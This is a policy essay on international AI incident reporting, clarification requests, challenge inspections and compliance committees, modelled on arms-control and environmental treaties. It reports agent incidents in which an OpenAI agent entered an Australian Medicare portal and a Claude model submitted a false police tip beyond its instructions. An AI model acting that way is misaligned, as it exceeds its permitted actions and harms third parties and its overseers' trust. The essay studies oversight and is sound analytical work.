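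The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) recounts from the Guardian's reporting that staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government itself therefore lost twelve days, which is a good argument for round-the-clock contact points like those in the nuclear convention.

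OpenAI said it needed time between discovery and notice for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dropped that defence at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

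The Philadelphia case was much less serious. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. On 18 July the model filled in a police form about an unsolved murder and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions prohibited logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

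In both cases, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incident. Taking mid-August as 15 August, OpenAI needed 58 days to discover the Medicare breach and another 26 to report it. Anthropic needed 72 days to discover the false tip and nine to report it. A deadline of five days from discovery would have cut the totals only from 84 and 81 days to 63 and 77. Such a deadline also gives a company some reason not to look hard for incidents, so the rules need either to add a duty to monitor or to start the deadline when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed. Earlier detection seems technically feasible, since OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review.

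The incidents also probably fell outside both sets of rules. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so California's deadline probably did not apply. The Medicare breach seems closer to the EU code's five-day category, but it is unclear whether the code covers an unreleased model's actions on an Australian server. Even if it does, the report would have gone to Brussels. Neither set of rules requires the company to tell the foreign government whose system its model entered.

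### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, have begun to set up a way for governments to warn each other. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a hotline in June 2024, soon after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. Official talks then lapsed for two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, welcomed Trump and Xi's decision in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, and found the long gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents.

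At a summit in Washington in late September, the two presidents agreed on the dialogue's form and on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Each statement has only one sentence about the channel. The White House statement does not specify how the channel will operate, which agencies will run it or which incidents call for its use, as Arab48 pointed out in *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

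The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The military understanding could matter a great deal, but it limits how AI is used, and these accounts added nothing about how the incident channel would work.

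The threshold may be the hardest part to settle. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm the channel with false tips and stray web forms, while a high one would exclude the early cases that governments could learn most from. Questions like those in the health regulations might help, since under them an event can qualify because it is unexpected and crosses a border, even if it has done little damage so far.

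Staffing is also undecided. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The people on duty would therefore need enough expertise to recognise such an incident and enough authority to escalate it at any hour.

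Neither government's statement obliges the other side to answer an alert, explain what happened or switch anything off. The nuclear convention does require a party to respond promptly to requests for more information. States adopted a companion convention on emergency assistance the same day. Under the health regulations, a notice can lead WHO to issue temporary recommendations.

Experience with military channels suggests that having no duty to answer is a weakness. When an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defense secretary asked for a call and his Chinese counterpart declined. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism with regular meetings and a narrow scope, informed by the two countries' maritime safety talks. Those talks have lasted since 1998, although China cancelled them in 2022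 over a congressional visit to Taiwan and did not resume them until 2024. Regular meetings would probably make officials more likely to answer a call, but the meetings could stop when relations are worst.

### Why the notice has to start with a company

Governments depend on developers for the facts of an incident, so Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. An agreement that gives governments 24 hours to notify each other is of little use if companies have 15 days to notify their own government. If a company took the 15 days California allows, and its government then took 48 hours to assess the incident and 24 hours to send a notice, the foreign government could wait 18 days from discovery without anyone breaking the rules. California's law lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government,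 but does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but that a developer that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent forms to government websites, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force said that notification was not optional. It named no penalties for late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), and its recommendations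 are due about 1 February 2027. China already requires many serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within four hours, but those rules chiefly concern an operator's own networks and may not cover an agent that breaks into someone else's.

Companies have understandable reasons to hold back reports. After OpenAI's email, Australia set up a taskforce that is considering whether the breach was a crime, and a nonprofit organisation has sued OpenAI over Hugging Face. A report can also help attackers if it describes an unfixed weakness. Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations anonymous in its October report, at their request and to protect their systems, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The security risk is a reason to delay publication, but hardly to delay telling the organisation that has to fix the weakness.

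American aviation offers one way to reduce the legal risk. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for prompt reports of accidents, as long as the protection excluded deliberate breaches and harm that the company could easily have prevented.

Governments can also be penalized for reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its advanced genomic sequencing. A government that reports a runaway agent might expect restrictions on its companies, or demands to inspect them.

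Rivalry adds to the reluctance. The day after Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said the United States was well ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A first notice could give only the time of the incident, the systems affected, the addresses the agent was using and a way to block it. That would be enough to help the other country defend a hospital, and would disclose very little about how the developer built the model.

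## Clarification requests and short-notice inspections

An incident report contains only what a company or government chose to include. A government that doubts the report can ask questions and, if the answers are unconvincing, request a short-notice inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has detailed rules for both steps, and parties can take either one without waiting for the annual conference. They have asked questions several times but have never requested a short-notice inspection.

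### Ten days to reply

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under *Article IX*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a party that suspects another can question it directly, and the other must answer within ten days. The party asking can also send its question through the OPCW's executive council, which must forward it within 24 hours. The suspected party then has ten days to answer, and the council passes on the answer within another 24 hours, so this exchange should take 12 days at most.

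A party that finds the answer inadequate can ask the council to obtain further clarification. The council may then have the director-general, who heads the secretariat, appoint experts to examine the available information, but this step has no deadline. If the party is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council. It can also request one of the full conference if its doubt is unresolved after 60 days, or earlier if the matter is urgent. A third of the members, currently 65 of 193, must support that request, and the session must open within 30 days.

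In June 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin used the council route to question Sudan, a few weeks after the United States had accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in its civil war. OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) dates their requests to 4, 11 and 16 June. The chairperson forwarded all three on 17 June, and council members had Sudan's reply by 23 June. The council has 24 hours from receipt to forward a request, so either Mauritania's letter took a long time to arrive or the council missed the deadline. In July the council "decided to remain seized of the matter", meaning that it kept the matter on its agenda. In October 2026, according to FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain was still asking Sudan to finish a national investigation and share the findings.

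Russia has also answered within the deadline without resolving the dispute. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died in an Arctic prison in 2024 from epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. On 5 March they requested clarification from Russia, and the chairperson forwarded the request the same day, according to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). That was the last day of the council's session, so members had almost no time to discuss the reply. France raised the matter again in a letter of 4 May, which the chairperson circulated in OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

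In February, Russia argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention and that the OPCW therefore could not consider it, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The argument is weak because the convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill, whether or not its schedules list it. But even an unconvincing reply meets the deadline if it arrives on time.

A clarification request is useful mainly because it puts a government's account on record while the facts are fresh. Inspectors could later test a claim such as Party A's that its data centre was only serving customers.

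### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under the same article, any party can request a *challenge inspection* of any place under another party's jurisdiction or control, including undeclared sites. The request must identify the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The director-general acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts assembling a team. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all the council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the requesting party nor the inspected party may take part in the decision.

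The rest of the timetable is in the convention's verification annex, under *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team lands | The director-general sends the inspected party the request and the location |
| Landing (hour 0) | The team presents its mandate at the point of entry |
| Hour 12 | The inspected party starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
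| Hour 24 | The inspected party accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| Hour 36 | The team reaches the perimeter, monitors exits and can take samples outside |
| Hour 108 | The team gets access inside the requested perimeter |
| 84 hours after access | The inspection ends, unless the inspected party agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
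| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report |

An inspected party that uses all the time it is allowed can keep inspectors out for five days after a 12-hour notice. Inspectors get access sooner at sites the party has already declared. At these sites, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and at most of them the briefing before access may take no more than three hours.

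Suppose the AI treaty in the invented case had copied these rules, Party B had requested an inspection on the morning of 10 March, and the team had landed a day later. Party A would have had to let the inspectors in by the evening of 15 March, about when the run exceeded the limit. Their preliminary report could have been ready around 23 March, four days before the run ended. If the site had been declared, they would have been inside by midday on 12 March, when the run had used about 8 × 10^25 operations and was still legal. A fast inspection is therefore much more useful if the treaty requires approval before a large run starts, because inspectors can check for that approval without waiting for the run to exceed the limit.

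Access inside the perimeter is "managed", meaning the inspectors and the inspected party negotiate what the team may see. The inspected party may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the team to a sample of buildings that the team chooses. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the suspicion. It can still break the rules and refuse entry, as North Korea did when the IAEA asked for a special inspection in 1993.

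### Why nobody has used it

The director-general confirmed in July 2025 that no party had requested a challenge inspection since 1997 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). This still seems to be true. The OPCW council's March 2026 report covers the questions to Sudan and Russia but mentions no inspection request, and Britain's October statement doesn't mention one either.

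States have hesitated to request challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even after accusing others of violating it. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the proceedings of an expert workshop, attributes the hesitation to politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear of being inspected in return. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, John Bolton, then the US under-secretary of state for arms control, also blamed the OPCW, which he called "a very troubled organization".

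The fear of retaliation seems well founded. In October 2021, 45 states gave Russia ten days to answer questions about the earlier poisoning of Navalny (Quinn, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, 2021). On 7 October Russia sent its own request to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden, and in November it circulated an assessment of their answers in *Note Verbale No. 54 from the Permanent Representation of the Russian Federation* (OPCW, 2021). Answering counter-questions takes a government some paperwork, whereas a counter-inspection could bring foreign experts to a military laboratory.

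An accuser also has to consider that the inspectors may find nothing. Tucker thought they were more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than filled munitions, which he considered an unlikely find, and a guilty government could claim that an inconclusive report cleared it. If such a report would hurt the accuser as much as proof would help it, a request is worthwhile only if proof is more likely than not. Few governments can be that confident about a site whose owner has had five days to clean it. In the 2024 Navalny case there may not even be a suitable site, since a toxin would be hard to find in a prison two years later.

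Parties have mostly preferred less confrontational missions. The OPCW has sent ad hoc teams to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Several of these governments were asking for help with an attack on their own territory, which is politically much easier than demanding entry to another country's. The think tank FDD (2026) urged the five European countries to request such a visit to verify their claims, and urged the United States and its partners to push for an investigation inside Russia.

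*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week after a suspected chemical attack in Douma. The timetable would have allowed it, since inspectors could have arrived, done their work and left in about nine days. But an inspection can only establish the facts, and the allies also wanted to punish the attack.

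The OPCW might also struggle to keep to the timetable. By the end of May 2025, 51 parties had not designated a point of entry, and about half had no arrangement on file for clearing a non-scheduled flight. In the workshop's fictional scenario, the secretariat needs to send 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to the country have ten free seats each a day, and no charter or military aircraft is available. Governments could fix most of these problems with forms and standing agreements. An AI inspectorate should have its visas, landing rights and equipment clearances in place before the treaty takes effect.

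### Proceed unless stopped, or only if approved

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council approve it within 96 hours of the request. During that time, the suspected party has up to 72 hours to offer an explanation. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. These procedures have never been used, because the treaty cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia.

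The choice of default matters most when governments do not want to take sides. Suppose that in each council 40 per cent of members support an inspection, 30 per cent oppose it and the rest abstain. In the chemical council, about 12 of the 41 members would vote to stop the inspection, far short of the 31 needed, so it would proceed. In the test-ban council, about 20 of the 51 members would vote to approve it, ten short of the 30 needed, so it would not go ahead. Abstentions therefore help the accuser in the chemical council and the accused in the test-ban council. Many governments would probably abstain if the United States and China accused each other of a secret training run.

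The approval rule can also delay an inspection by up to four days. This delay is tolerable under the test-ban treaty because an underground explosion causes aftershocks for weeks and leaves radioactive gases such as argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. Inspectors who arrive on the sixth day can still find both. Under an AI agreement, however, a data centre's operator could delete its logs before a council had agreed on an agenda.

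A vote beforehand does protect an innocent party from a malicious request. Under the chemical convention, most of that protection comes afterwards, when the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay some of the costs. The test-ban council can also suspend an abuser's right to request inspections. The temptation to abuse this right would be stronger for AI, because a look inside a competitor's data centre is worth a great deal. But no party has requested an inspection under the chemical convention, despite its low bar, so its experience gives more reason to worry about too few inspections than too many.

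Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes once an inspection begins. Inspectors submit a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to end it. An AI agreement could vary the rule by how intrusive each step is. Inspectors could count chips and seal records unless the council stopped them, but could need its approval to examine code or model weights.

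### Consultation without inspectors

The Vienna Document, a set of politically binding military transparency measures among the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), sets an even shorter deadline for answering questions. A state worried about another's unusual military activity can request an explanation, and the other must reply within 48 hours. If the first state is not satisfied with the reply, it can call for a meeting to be held within another 48 hours.

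Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022 to ask about Russian forces near its border and in Crimea. Russia missed the deadline, and Ukraine requested an emergency meeting on 13 February, according to Akarinohon's *Vienna Document*. Russia invaded on 24 February. The procedure produced no explanation and did not prevent the invasion, but within two days other governments had a clear missed deadline to consider alongside their satellite images.

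Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the document to make military uses of AI more transparent and predictable. The 48-hour clarification request seems especially easy to copy, since it requires no inspectorate and a government with nothing to hide can answer quickly. But it would work less well for AI than for troops and tanks, which other governments could see for themselves, because a satellite image of a busy data centre does not show what it is computing.

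Since 1991, an agreed consultation procedure has also let any party to the Biological Weapons Convention call a formal meeting of all parties, to open within 60 days of the request. The parties have held two such meetings. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, from a plane that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft visible to an airliner. The parties met in August 1997 and asked the meeting's chairman and his deputies to consider the evidence. In December, 14 months after the flight, the chairman and deputies reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time.

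Russia called the second meeting in 2022 over its claims that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it. The parties met in August and September but reached no consensus on Russia's questions, and in November the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation. Both meetings showed that an accuser can get a hearing within about two months, but neither settled the facts. Delegates had documents and rival experts, but no investigators who could take samples and report to all the parties.

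### What inspectors could check in a data centre

An AI inspectorate could check buildings and hardware first. Within a few days, inspectors could count the chips, compare serial numbers with a register and trace the cables. A run on 100,000 chips needs very fast links between them, which an operator would struggle to remove overnight. Electricity companies and chip makers also hold records that the operator cannot edit.

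This would establish a site's capabilities but not how it has been used, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Large training runs have often left a recognisable pattern, because the chips exchange updates in step and their power use rises and falls together. But developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the successful ones. Generating those answers looks much like serving customers, so an explanation like Party A's could be hard to disprove from outside the machines.

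Inspectors could resolve more questions with chip logs if they could trust them. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors could retrieve later. They would then need to examine only a sample of chips. If a violator confined its run to 1 per cent of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of including none of the chips used. Using fewer chips makes the run harder to find but also much slower. On 1,000 of the chips in the invented case, it would take almost four years to reach 10^26 operations. The detection estimate assumes that the operator has not removed the chips used for the run or tampered with their software.

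The third kind of evidence is training records, which consist of the code, the data and the saved intermediate versions of the model, known as checkpoints. Inspectors could start from one checkpoint, repeat the training on a computer they trust and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Forged records would have to pass this test wherever the inspectors chose to apply it. But repeating even 1 per cent of the invented run within the 84 hours of a chemical inspection would take about 7,400 chips of the same kind, so inspectors would have to choose a far smaller sample or continue the work after leaving the site.

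Even genuine records would not have settled Party A's final defence, that the company had trained two separate models. Inspectors could have found that the models were later merged, but the committee would still have had to rule on the defence.

### What an inspection would expose

The chemical convention's rules on managed access would work poorly at a data centre. They allow a site to log off its computers to protect business secrets. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still see the tanks and pipes, but at a data centre the computers hold most of the evidence. Exit monitoring also leaves a gap, because inspectors may examine goods vehicles leaving the site but not people, and a large model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. An operator could also send the weights out over the network before the inspectors arrived.

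The owner has good reasons to resist wider access. A rival that copied the model's weights would have the finished product, and one that learned details of the training method could save months of research. The same machines may also hold customers' private data or military work. According to Tucker, British officials who ran trial inspections at government sites concluded that no building is too sensitive for some form of access, provided the owner prepares carefully. Those trials involved small teams in a friendly country, so they are only modest evidence of how a rival government would behave.

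One of the convention's protections transfers well. An inspected party can limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the convention, without revealing what else is in it. For AI, inspectors could bring a sealed computer that repeats part of a training run and reports only whether that part matches the records and how many operations it took. The inspected party would have to trust that the device won't leak information, and the inspectors would have to trust that it has no hidden way to falsify the result.

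Researchers disagree about how close such methods are to being ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious. It describes six largely independent approaches, which use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. It concludes that these could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that many of the ideal technical solutions are not ready, but argues that physical access to data centres can often replace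 them.

Much of this disagreement depends on how much intrusion governments would tolerate. Inspectors with full access could do a lot today, while equipment that protects secrets would take longer to develop. Governments have never asked for intrusive access under the chemical convention, even at sites with much less commercial value, which gives some reason to doubt the full-access option. Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to work on thousands of high-end chips. Smaller projects would be harder to verify by any of these methods, and a challenge inspection cannot help with a hidden data centre until someone can supply its location.

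Preserving evidence is easier than examining it. An AI agreement could require operators of large clusters to keep logs and checkpoints for, say, six months, with a sealed copy on site that neither side could open alone. Inspectors could not read the copy until the parties had settled their dispute about access, and an honest company would pay for little more than storage. If a company deleted the originals, the sealed copy would remain. If it destroyed both, the compliance committee could treat the missing records as evidence against the party responsible for the company.

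## Committees and councils that decide between full meetings

Sealed logs are of little use until somebody with authority examines them and decides how to respond. Between full conferences, smaller bodies do this, and agreements give them different amounts of authority. Some can only recommend a response to the conference. Others can act at once, although the conference may later reverse their decisions. A few make decisions that are final, at least in practice.

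These committees and councils rarely have the power to make final decisions. The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, came close, because a party could appeal only by arguing that the procedure had been unfair. The OPCW's executive council has this power over challenge inspections, because its members have 12 hours to stop one and no later conference can undo an inspection that has already taken place.

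### Recommendations only: the ozone committee and Russia

The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee can only make recommendations, and the annual meeting of the parties decides what to do. Under the procedure in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a party with doubts about another party's conduct writes to the secretariat with supporting evidence. The secretariat forwards the complaint to the accused party within two weeks, the accused party normally has three months to reply, and the papers must reach the committee within six months. The committee usually meets twice a year, so its ten members might not discuss a complaint for up to a year. The secretariat can also start a case, and a party can report itself.

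In May 1995, Russia and four other former communist countries announced that they might miss their obligations. Russia was due to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 January 1996, and it wanted up to five more years. The committee treated the announcement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one, according to Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*. The committee found nothing in the protocol that allowed an extension for a single party, and its talks with Russia broke down over monitoring and trade. It sent its recommendations to the annual meeting that December without Russia's agreement.

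At the meeting, Russia objected to the trade restrictions and demanded a vote. The secretariat answered that, under the parties' established practice, a decision with only one objector still passed by consensus, with the objection noted in the report. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". The parties had overridden an objector only once before, on a technical point raised by Japan, and never in a decision against the objecting party itself.

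The decision let Russia continue exporting the chemicals to its industrialised ex-Soviet neighbours, provided those countries did not resell them. It also recommended international aid, to be paid only if Russia resolved with the committee any questions about its reports. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* (1995), Russia was still in compliance, but the parties expected a breach in 1996. They could act before the breach because Russia had first raised the problem in October 1994, more than a year before the deadline.

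The aid gave the committee more influence between annual meetings than its formal powers suggest. Much of the money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, which first granted $8.6 million. Before approving a second instalment in 1996, the fund's council asked for the committee's opinion. It then required the secretariat to confirm, before any payment, that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. A committee on AI might gain similar influence if countries that export chips agreed to consult it before approving sales to a party under review.

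The parties formally found Russia in non-compliance in 1996. Its CFC consumption fell that year from 20,990 to 12,345 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. In 1998, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, the parties agreed to treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it kept to a new schedule that ended on 1 June 2000. They warned that they might otherwise cut off its supply of the chemicals. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* confirms. The parties commended it in 2002, after its data for 2001 showed a complete phase-out.

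Russia therefore finished almost exactly five years after the original deadline. In effect, it got the grace period the parties had refused to grant, but with annual reviews and conditions on its aid.

In November 2025, the parties completely suspended a country's trade in a controlled chemical for the first time. North Korea had committed to producing no HCFCs in 2023 but reported almost 25 weighted tonnes of these refrigerants, which damage the ozone layer. The committee had repeatedly asked for explanations and a new plan, and the parties had issued cautions at three earlier annual meetings, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*. The suspension lasts until North Korea's data show that it is back in compliance, unless the parties decide otherwise. North Korea did not attend the meeting, and the other parties approved the committee's text without any real discussion,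 according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), so the full meeting apparently added little scrutiny.

### Acting first: trade suspensions under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) gives its Standing Committee more freedom. The full conference meets only every three years, and the next is due in November 2028, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife trade body to meet in Geneva* (2026). The committee is a group of parties that represent the world's regions. Between conferences, it can recommend that all other parties stop trading with a country in some or all of the species the convention covers.

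Under the compliance guide that CITES parties use, recommending a suspension is a late step. The secretariat first raises a problem with the country concerned and gives it reasonable time to correct it. If that fails, the secretariat takes the case to the Standing Committee. Unless the committee rejects the case as trivial, it lets the country comment. It can then offer help, demand special reports, issue a warning or request an action plan with a timetable. It recommends a suspension if the problem persists and the country shows no intention of solving it. The conference may review the committee's actions, but the suspension takes effect without waiting for that review.

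Mexico's case shows that the system can impose and lift a suspension quickly, without a committee meeting. In late 2022 the committee requested a plan to tackle illegal trade in totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder fetches high prices in China. It also agreed that the secretariat would announce a suspension if Mexico failed to produce an adequate plan by 28 February 2023. The secretariat judged the plan inadequate and announced the suspension on 27 March, in CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023). It withdrew the suspension 17 days later, on 13 April, after Mexico had improved the plan.

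The committee has used the same method for missing reports. In 2018 it told the secretariat to check whether nine countries, including Iceland and Somalia, had failed to file annual reports for three years in a row without a good reason. If they had, the secretariat was to announce a suspension 60 days after a final deadline. The committee makes the political decision in session, and the secretariat only has to establish whether the condition has been met. An AI council could agree in advance what should happen if, say, a data centre operator refused entry to inspectors.

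Lifting a suspension can involve much more judgement. The committee reviews suspensions at its regular meetings and withdraws one when the country has solved the problem or made "sufficient progress". On 4 November 2026 it lifted a suspension it had imposed on Laos in 2023 over wildlife trafficking and poor regulation of tiger and bear farms. A 2025 investigation had identified 35 illegal wildlife shops in two Lao cities, and six or seven were still active in August 2026, according to UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* (2026). Laos must still introduce quotas, reliable identification of animals and pre-export inspections before it can resume exporting live macaques for research.

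Some conservationists called the decision premature. Debbie Banks of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, wants Laos to prosecute the people who run the trafficking networks, not only make arrests and seizures. Her objection points to a weakness in the "sufficient progress" test, which lets the committee reward partial reform but gives outsiders no clear way to check its judgement. North Korea's suspension depends on reported tonnages, which is a more objective condition, though a country could meet it with false figures.

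A suspension under CITES is technically only advice, because the convention uses the word "recommendations" and does not oblige anyone to stop trading with the country concerned, as John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, points out. Other parties are still expected to comply, and over 30 suspensions were in place in January 2024. Suspensions work because importing countries turn shipments away. An AI council could use the same approach for chip exports, but it would not work against a country that makes its own chips.

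### The Aarhus rapporteur

One person can act faster than a committee. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member states, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. It also forbids governments to persecute or harass people for using those rights, but someone facing imminent arrest cannot wait for the next session of the convention's compliance committee. In October 2021 the parties created a rapid-response mechanism, and in June 2022 they elected Michel Forst, a French human rights expert, to run it as special rapporteur.

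Anyone can complain to the rapporteur, on their own behalf or someone else's. If the threat is urgent, he can ask the government concerned for immediate protection measures without consulting the committee. He can also approach the government privately through diplomats, or make a public statement. In February 2024 he visited a wood in southern France where police had surrounded protesters living in trees on the route of a planned motorway. Within about a week he publicly called on the authorities to let food and drinking water through and to stop depriving the protesters of sleep.

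The rapporteur cannot compel a government to act, and the committee still decides whether a government has breached the convention. These limits make it easier for governments to let one person act alone. A similar official for AI could ask a government to pause a suspicious run or preserve its records on the day a credible report arrived. A cooperative government might agree, and if it refused, the council would have something definite to discuss when it met.

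### Ten members, one accused

A council that can give binding orders needs a voting rule. Consensus would let any one member block an order. A *qualified majority* requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds, and the treaty has to specify whether the share is of all members or of the votes cast. In a *written vote*, members reply by letter or email instead of meeting. In a *silence procedure*, the chair circulates a text and it passes unless a member objects by a deadline.

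Suppose an AI council has ten members and must decide whether to order one of them, A, to switch off a training cluster. Six members support the order. A and its ally B oppose it, and the other two abstain or stay silent because they do not want to offend anyone.

| Rule | If A takes part | If A is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Fails (A and B object) | Fails (B objects) |
| Consensus minus one | Fails (A and B object) | Passes (only B objects) |
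| Two thirds of all members | Fails (6 of 10, needs 7) | Passes (6 of 9, needs 6) |
| Two thirds of votes cast | Passes (6 of 8) | Passes (6 of 7) |
| Written vote, two thirds of all members, one supporter replies late | Fails (5 of 10, needs 7) | Fails (5 of 9, needs 6) |
| Silence procedure | Fails (A and B object) | Fails (B objects) |
| Order stands unless two thirds of members object | Passes (2 of 10 object) | Passes (1 of 9 objects) |

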